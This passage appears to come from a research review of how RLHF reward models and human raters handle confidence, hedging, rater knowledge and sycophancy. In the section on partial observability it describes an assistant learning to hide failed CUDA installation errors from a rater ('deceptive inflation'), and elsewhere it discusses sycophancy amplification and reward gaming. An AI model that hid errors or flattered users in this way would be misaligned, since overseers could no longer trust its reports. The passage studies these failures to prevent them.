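Language models that judged the same kind of answers, also with reference answers, were less consistent. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's right answers when they were plain, but only 73.7% when they contained a hedge. It accepted 17.9% of the plain wrong answers and 11.4% of the hedged ones. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, hedging would lower the reward for both right and wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones in both groups. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide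 a definitive answer, but", also come close to refusing to answer, which may explain part of GPT-4o's reaction. Both judges are now old, but the comparison shows that giving a judge a reference answer is not enough to make it treat doubt sensibly.

### The same answer with more or less confidence

Hedged answers are more often wrong, so researchers can isolate the effect of expressed confidence by giving a reward model the same answer twice and changing only the confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence version of a response, even when the dataset marked that response as rejected. When the better response carried a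 low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse response much more often than without the scores.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with doubt expressed in words and answers they knew to be right or wrong. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on four sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge. They argue that a reward model that can answer the question should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer (a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d in the derivation).

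None of the five reward models followed this order. All of them scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers significantly more often than the reverse. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Four of the five were at or near the state of the art, so the problem extends beyond older systems like the one Zhou and colleagues tested. If a is greater than b and d is greater than c, a language model gets a higher reward for sounding sure, however unlikely it is to be right.

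These tests are much cleaner than counting hedges in existing data, but they show even less about what the raters knew. The researchers knew which answers were right, but the people or systems that rated the training data may not have. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so raters probably never rewarded "Confidence: 9" directly. The reward models must have generalized from something else, such as the tone of chosen responses or text from their earlier training.

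A reward model can also exaggerate any dislike raters have of expressed doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on their four datasets with questions about capital cities and openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, but in the training data they chose hedged texts only 9% less often. The gap shows that a reward model's scores are a poor guide to the strength of raters' preferences, though its size may not carry over to ordinary answers because the training data didn't consist of bare openings.

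### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections that do not require anyone to know the correct answer. The first retrains the reward model on existing pairs of chosen and rejected responses, each with a high and a low confidence score attached. It minimizes

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the function that the Bradley-Terry formula uses to turn a reward difference into a probability. The reward model thus learns to score a chosen response higher when it comes with high confidence, and a rejected response higher when it comes with low confidence.

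The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence statement from a response, obtains the ordinary reward r for what remains, and then pays

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points. One that scores a point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8.

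The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

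| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both corrections reduced the calibration error, but neither made the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The model apparently became less confident overall, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. The adjusted reward did slightly better on grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, where calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.155 and separation between right and wrong answers rose from 0.52 to 0.56.

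In Leng and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B had lower calibration error after ordinary PPO than before RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. One likely reason for the drop is that the model answered more questions correctly, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that always claims to be confident. For Mistral 7B, most of the changes were tiny.

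A deeper limitation is that both corrections treat responses that raters approve of as correct. If raters who are guessing choose the Mercury response over the Jupiter one, the retrained reward model learns that the Mercury response deserves high confidence. The method saves the expense of collecting correct answers, but without them, any mistake in the ratings also affects when the model learns to sound sure.

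Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty on hedging without using preference ratings. They recorded a model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed this component from the model's activity. Every corrected model tended to score direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that the models already encoded some information about which answers were doubtful, and that a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

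Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1% after the correction. A related correction for statements of low, medium or high confidence was harder to get right. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Fein and colleagues tested only the corrected reward models, so it is still unknown whether a policy trained on them would hedge at the right times.

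### A listener who does not know the answer

A rater who doesn't know the correct answer can judge well whether a response sounds convincing, but not whether it is right. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore separates these two judgments. A language model writes ten answers to each trivia question. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the answer and decides whether to accept each response, while a program compares each response with the reference answer. The researchers instruct the listener model to ignore its own knowledge. Because it has difficulty doing this, they also delete the answer itself from the text, so that the model has to judge by the wording.

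They ranked the four possible results as follows:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

If accepted answers sound sure and rejected answers hedge, then a equals c, b is lower, and d is lowest. Any values in that order put the threshold between 50% and 100%, so a model should sound sure only if it is more likely right than wrong. The researchers turned 10,000 questions into about 14,000 preference pairs and trained on them with DPO.

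The researchers then tested the method on people. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers that Mistral 7B gave before and after training. The researchers discarded questions whose answers the crowdworkers already knew, so the raters were uninformed by design.

| Answers from | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
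| Model trained with a listener | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

After training, the number of wrong answers that people accepted fell by 47%, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, was 76% for the original model and 41% for the trained model. In contrast, Wen and colleagues had found that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. The people who judged the answers lacked knowledge in both cases, but here the training signal came from a listener combined with an answer key.

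The human test was small, and some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. In the larger automatic test, Mistral 7B gave no answer to 25% of questions after training, up from less than 1%. These were mostly questions that the original model tended to get wrong, but a user who wants a best guess may not consider this an improvement. For the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had already tuned for conversation, the share of unanswered questions rose only from 2% to 5%.

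Training with the simulated listener raised the separation between Mistral's right and wrong answers, as judged by that listener, from 0.54 to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58, so it is apparently not enough to teach a model to sound right only when it is right.

The ranking gives a wrong answer that the listener rejects the same value as a right answer that the listener accepts, so a model could in principle score perfectly by always giving wrong answers in a doubtful tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not find this, and accuracy on the questions that the trained models did answer was generally similar to before training. But training for longer, or training a more capable model, would also require some reward for correct answers.

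### Scoring stated confidence against correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a reward with that property, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The first term rewards correct answers. The second subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the actual outcome, a measure called the Brier score that weather forecasters have long used. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

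If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and admitting it earns zero.

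Other measures of calibration can fail this test. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches 1. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if the model correctly states 50% confidence. A wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for measures whose penalties have a suitable limit.

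The reward also fits the earlier derivation. If a model can state a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6, then a = 0.99, b = 0.84, c = −0.36 and d = −0.81. The threshold is 75%, halfway between the two options, so the model should state whichever confidence is closer to the actual probability that its answer is correct.

The researchers compared RLCR with training that only rewards right answers. Under that training, a equals b and c equals d, so the wording doesn't affect the reward, while a guess always has a chance of earning more than "I don't know". Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that this "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions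 so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model was trained on, with accuracy about one point lower. On other tests it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on those other tests but not on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose enough to come closer to the model's confidence.

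A program computes this reward, so neither hindsight bias nor a confident tone can affect it. But like other verifiable rewards, RLCR needs an answer that a program can check. It also trains the model to report its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues did not test whether the model's ordinary wording became more cautious when its confidence was low, and many users will see only the wording.

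### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Recent models still give most of their wrong answers without a verbal hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions without asking them to express confidence. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

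Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But the wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Each question also had a version that left out essential information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of these incomplete questions. When they guessed, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of the wrong guesses and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

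The exact figures depend on how the researchers classified wording. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so a broader definition of hedging would lower the 75.3% figure. The two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately at first, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the study included no proprietary models.

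Sadi and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not why they wrote it. The models were trained in different ways, and rewarding only right answers could make them as reluctant to hedge as training on ratings from people who dislike doubt would.

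## What does a reward model learn from raters who know different things?

A reward model normally learns from many raters, and only some of them know the answer to a given question. The reward for a correct answer therefore depends on how many raters know it is correct.

### When only a minority knows the answer

Suppose raters compare a plain right answer with a persuasive wrong one, like the Jupiter and Mercury responses. In this invented example, informed raters choose the right answer 90% of the time and uninformed raters 40% of the time. If a share q of the raters is informed, the right answer wins a share

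P = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

of the comparisons. It earns the higher reward only if P is above 50%, which requires more than 20% of the raters to be informed. The last column of the table shows how often the best policy under this reward would give each answer, if the starting model gave both equally often and the penalty weight were 0.1.

| Informed raters | Choices for the right answer | Reward lead of the right answer | Right to wrong answers after training |
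|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 1 to 58 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 1 to 7 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 490 to 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

When 10% of raters know the correct answer, the wrong answer's lead is half as large as when none do, but training still pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not help. Taking majority votes would make the bias worse, because a single rater picks the right answer 45% of the time, while the majority of a panel of eleven picks it only 37% of the time.

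A good average can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of the comparisons concern everyday topics, where 60% of raters are informed, and 10% concern specialist topics, where only 5% are. Raters choose the right answer in 67% of all comparisons, which looks respectable. But a reward model that fits both kinds of topic exactly will score the right answer 0.85 higher than the wrong one on everyday topics and 0.30 lower on specialist topics, so it will rank 90% of the pairs correctly and every specialist pair incorrectly.

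Testing the reward model on further ratings from the same people would not reveal the error. On specialist topics, a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher matches 57.5% of their choices, compared with 42.5% for one that scores the right answer higher.

A reward model might avoid some of the raters' bias, because developers usually build it from a language model that may already have learned the correct answers. It could learn from ratings on everyday topics that raters prefer correct answers, and apply this to specialist topics where it has seen few ratings. But the more specialist ratings it trains on, the more likely it is to learn that this preference is less reliable on those topics.

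### What the labels leave out

The reward model cannot separate the choices of informed raters from those of uninformed raters. A response that 45% of raters choose scores 0.20 lower than the other response, whether few raters understood the question or both responses were right and raters slightly preferred the other's style. If the data recorded which raters were informed, a developer could fit the two groups separately, obtain score differences of 2.20 for informed raters and −0.41 for uninformed raters, and train on the informed raters' figure.

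*Distributional Preference Learning* calls such missing information hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. It could be a rater's knowledge, identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. The paper shows that hidden context doesn't distort the ranking of responses if it adds the same kind of random variation to every response. A rater's knowledge doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers their opinion of persuasive wrong answers in particular. The paper also proves that no method can always recover, from comparisons alone, the average value that people place on each response, even with unlimited data.

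An average of raters' preferences is the wrong target when the raters differ in what they know. Counting everyone's view makes sense for differences in taste, but if some raters have mistaken Mercury's year for its day, the average includes their error.

A reward model can at least detect that its data lacks information that affected the ratings. The paper's method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The researchers tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Another version, which used a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range, ranked a harmful response above a safe one for 13.4% of prompts designed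 to elicit harm, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model.

This caution works for harmful responses because one group of raters strongly objects to them and few raters object to the safe alternative. It would help less in the mixed-rater example, where people disagree about both answers and the method cannot identify which side knows more. Disagreement is also generally a poor sign of ignorance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in the datasets it examined came from factors such as vague tasks and differences in response style.

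When several people rate each pair, a developer can try to work out who is reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, alternate between estimating which response in each pair is truly better and estimating how often each rater identifies it. They then give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. One dataset they used, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including experts. Their method discarded 29% of these pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on the resulting data, beat an older GPT-4 model on 46.6% of difficult prompts, up from 43.7% with simple voting. Most gains in other setups were similarly small, and a few scores fell slightly.

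The method infers reliability from patterns of agreement, which can fail when few raters are informed. On the specialist topics in the example, most raters prefer the wrong answer. An uninformed rater agrees with this majority 60% of the time and an expert only 10% of the time, so the expert looks unreliable. The method could still identify experts who also rate everyday topics, where the majority is right, but it gives each rater a single score across all subjects. It also requires data on who gave each rating. Huang and colleagues' second dataset lacks this information, so they used each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for the rater.

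*RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method that gives less weight to raters whose labels conflict with the preferences of the model being trained. If those preferences reflect a common misconception, the method may treat an expert who keeps correcting it as a source of noise.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even a single, consistent rater's choices can lead to an inaccurate reward model if the rater sees too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a policy that knows everything that happens and a rater who sees only part of it. The rater forms a belief about the rest, uses it to estimate the expected quality of everything that happened, and chooses between two cases according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer fits the reward as if the rater had seen everything. The main results assume that the same events always look the same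 to the rater and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions optimistic because real people are less consistent.

Under these assumptions, RLHF maximizes how good the policy's behavior looks to the rater. This can differ from how good it is:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

When the policy that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. This means the rater overestimates it more, which the researchers call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification, or both. Neither definition depends on the model's intent.

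In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error message. The rater sees only a log. If the log does not mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the driver or it hid a failure. The table gives the average true and apparent values for two versions of this example that the researchers tested.

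| What the assistant does | CUDA works 50% of the time, rater suspects a hidden failure at 50%: true / apparent | CUDA works 10% of the time, rater suspects a hidden failure at 90%: true / apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

With the more trusting rater, the assistant learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because hiding errors looks better to the rater than logging them honestly but is worse. With the suspicious rater, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But a silent log looks like a cover-up to this rater, so the assistant learns to attempt the CUDA installation and show the failure. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up true value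 to avoid being underestimated.

The rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues measured after training resembles deceptive inflation. In text, overjustification might be a correct answer padded with reasoning that the user does not need but that reassures a doubtful rater. If so, making raters more suspicious would not be enough, because it could replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

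### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened rather than what did happen. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not fully determine the reward.

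The correction failed for the trusting rater in the table. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of these two kinds of success, and a learner could wrongly assign an especially high reward to success with error messages turned off. Lang and colleagues prove that when ratings do determine the reward completely, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

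Raters often see a language model's whole response but lack the knowledge to judge it. For example, a rater may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case. They describe a response by its features, such as correctness, and assume that a rater adds up the value of the features the rater believes are present.

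To see how the correction could work, suppose a rater gives 1 point for correctness and 0.5 for a confident tone. On hard questions, this rater assumes that confident answers are correct and hesitant ones are wrong, so a confident answer scores 1.5 and a hesitant one 0. These scores don't show how much of the 1.5 is for tone. But on easy questions, the rater gives a correct but hesitant answer 1 point, so the other 0.5 must be for tone. The developer can then work out that a confident wrong answer to a hard question deserves 0.5 instead of 1.5.

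In the general theory, ratings determine the reward if the rater's beliefs vary enough across everything they rate to separate the features that matter. But the developer also has to know that the answer to the hard question was wrong. Modeling beliefs can recover what raters value, but the facts have to come from another source. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply both the features and a model of the rater's beliefs, which would not have to be exact, but they have not tested this. Hindsight simulation is more direct, because it shows raters some of the missing facts.

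Raters' beliefs can also change easily. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, one group first watched a simulated car drive safely and another watched it crash. The group that saw the crash then preferred cautious driving more often in videos where every car drove legally (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Still, a model of what raters believe may need to account for what they have recently seen.

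### From a biased reward to a biased policy

Whether training enlarges a bias depends on the reward and on what the starting model already tends to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for an idealized form of RLHF. They consider questions in which the user states a false belief, and responses that either agree with it or correct it. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, r the reward and w the penalty weight. Let M be the average of exp(r/w) within each group of responses. After training, the share that agrees is

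p × M(agree) / (p × M(agree) + (1 − p) × M(correct))

so agreement increases exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring responses in each group count the most, especially when the penalty weight is low.

Suppose all the corrections have a reward of 0. Nine out of ten agreeing responses are smooth and beat a correction 60% of the time, so their reward is 0.41. The tenth is clumsy and loses 99% of the time, so its reward is −4.60. Agreeing responses have the lower average reward, at about −0.09, so extremely light training makes the model agree slightly less. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, training almost eliminates the clumsy responses and makes the smooth ones much more common, so a model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 98% of the time.

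Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify if a model almost never endorses the false belief. But strong training can still have a large effect. In the same example, it raises the model's rate of agreement with the false belief from 1% to 34%.

They also trace the bias back to the ratings. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correction, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing one to ln(P / (1 − P)), then average over these pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. In that case, light training increases agreement. If the formula fits imperfectly, the result still holds if the average is large enough relative to the error. For example, if all the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points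 on average, the average has to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 55.5% of the time.

Raters could favor responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception and think the response is right. The second explanation is a case of uninformed rating. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena.

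One test of how often rewards favor agreement used 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidate responses grew, choosing the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, similar to the split between everyday and specialist topics in the mixed-rater example.

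The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false belief. When agreement would otherwise increase, the smallest sufficient penalty is

w × ln(M(agree) / M(correct))

or 0.39 in the example, which brings agreement back to 50%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the result is the one closest to ordinary RLHF. It stops training from making sycophancy worse but does not remove what was there before.

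Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They note that it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model in training might learn to fool. It also applies only where the user is wrong, so using it requires knowing which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would avoid this requirement but discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The penalty is therefore most practical where informed judgment is already available.

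### Preferences that people do not share

These theorems assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences with limited error. Real reward models can also acquire preferences that people do not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to contain more of that feature, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided. The study then tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

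On average, more of a feature such as jargon or vagueness made a reward model more likely to prefer a response (a correlation of +0.36) but made people slightly less likely to prefer it (−0.12). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. People chose the sycophantic response about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

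The training data may partly explain the gap. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models may have turned the slight advantage for jargon into a general rule, much as an earlier reward model exaggerated raters' dislike of hedges. But the experiment used different people from those who labeled the training data, and the rewriting made each feature unusually noticeable, so some of the gap could reflect different raters or a different task.

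Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected response contained more of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but the training overcorrected for sycophancy and lists, where disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% and from 12.6% to 17.3%, respectively. The method works only for features a developer has thought to look for. It can teach a reward model to stop favoring jargon, but a plainly worded wrong answer could still beat a right one if most raters did not know which was right.

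## How can ratings be collected so that knowledge helps more than it distorts?

A reward model cannot learn which answer is right from raters who don't know, so developers have to bring that knowledge into the rating process. They can hire people who already have it, give raters material to check answers against, or tell them the answer. The table compares six designs, some of which developers can combine.

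| Design | Gain | Cost | Left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | They catch errors without needing an answer key | High pay, and few suitable people | Experts may underestimate how hard a question is, and they disagree with each other |
| Supplied sources | Every rater has the same evidence | Someone has to find good sources | Raters may miss the relevant passage or trust a poor source |
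| Raters' own research | Nobody has to prepare sources | Many minutes per question | Raters may look for support for what they have just read |
| Reference answer first | Raters can check the final answer quickly | Each question needs a correct reference answer | Hindsight bias and reference bias |
| Blind rating, then disclosed rating | One judgment is free of hindsight | Two ratings and a reference answer | The second rating may change for unrelated reasons |
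| Separate scores for correctness, clarity and tone | Developers can see why a response won | More questions for each response | A general impression may affect every score |

### Hiring knowledge or supplying it

Experts are expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, researchers offered experts $250 an hour and had three people judge each example. If each expert judges ten examples an hour, each example costs $75. Experts' knowledge is also limited to their own fields. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, reports that annotators had trouble judging some pairs of responses outside their field, including in mathematics and programming.

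Experts also disagree with each other: in MultiPref, the dataset with both expert and ordinary raters, two experts who judged the same pair of responses disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Some of this is presumably a matter of taste, because they were choosing the better response, not just the correct one. Expert and crowd labels still produced the same ranking of language models. Crowdworkers may therefore be good enough for comparing models overall, but a reward model learns from individual pairs, where the choice of raters matters more.

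Sources can partly make up for a lack of expertise. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. One group of raters worked without the fact-checker's output, and nine other groups saw different parts or versions of it.

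On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted passages were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023), and no other kind of help raised accuracy significantly. When raters also saw the verdict with its reasoning or a confidence score, they relied too much on the fact-checker, doing better than unassisted raters when it was right but worse when it was wrong.

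The benefit of sources is uncertain, because one result at p = 0.023 among nine kinds of help could be due to chance. The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice, so sources may mainly help beginners. By that round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the fact-checker's full output made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences.

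### When research increases misplaced confidence

Raters who do their own research may find only what supports the response in front of them. In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI, 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

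Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing they had found specifically disputed its answer.

Final accuracy was 74%, and 73% for the half of participants who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accepting every answer without research would have scored 75%. An extended version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), also titled *Confirmation bias*, lists basic pay of $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48.

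The research helped somewhat, since participants moved toward the AI's answer less when it was wrong. The questions were also very hard for laypeople, and experts judged that only 39% of the AI's suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to help. Everyone in the two main groups read the AI's answer before researching, so the experiment cannot show whether research would work better before reading the answer. A developer could ask raters to look up the question before they open the responses.

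Raters who compare two conflicting answers may also be less easily misled than those who read only one. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of them AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it seemed to help on questions the AI had answered incorrectly.

### What reference pictures change

For some judgments, raters need to know what something looks like. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six professional annotators about AI-generated images of landmarks, artistic styles and named things such as characters and products. A typical question was whether an image depicted the Eiffel Tower. Three image generators produced the images from 30 prompts. Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time.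 When a program placed three reference pictures next to each image, the rate fell to 2.5%.

The researchers did not check the answers against known correct ones, so it is unknown whether the pictures also improved accuracy. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa. Alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when annotators could grade similarity instead of answering yes or no. Even the first increase is uncertain, because the confidence intervals (0.25 to 0.68 and 0.47 to 0.66) overlap heavily.

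Agreement can also rise because all the annotators rely on the same misleading picture. If the program retrieved photographs of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas, six annotators could agree on a wrong answer. To measure accuracy, researchers could include images whose subject they already know, along with some close imitations, and count the mistakes annotators make with and without the retrieved pictures.

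Many of the "unsure" answers would otherwise have been guesses that looked the same as informed judgments. If developers offered an "unsure" button for preference ratings and kept the answers, they would have some record of which raters were uninformed.

### Scoring correctness apart from clarity and tone

An overall rating combines judgments that depend on different knowledge. A rater needs to know the answer to judge correctness, but can judge whether a response is easy to follow without knowing it, and may judge this better that way.

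The experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* judged correctness separately from preference. All three agreed about correctness 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the researchers improved the instructions, partly by telling experts to focus on major errors. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), by contrast, six annotators compared answers to programming requests on seven qualities, including clarity and tone, and were explicitly told not to judge correctness.

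Breaking a judgment into smaller parts can make it more consistent. When Eldesokey and colleagues had annotators check the text in generated images, agreement was 0.63 when they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the text was right and 0.89 when they marked each word. Raters of a written response could mark each factual claim, although claims are harder to separate than words.

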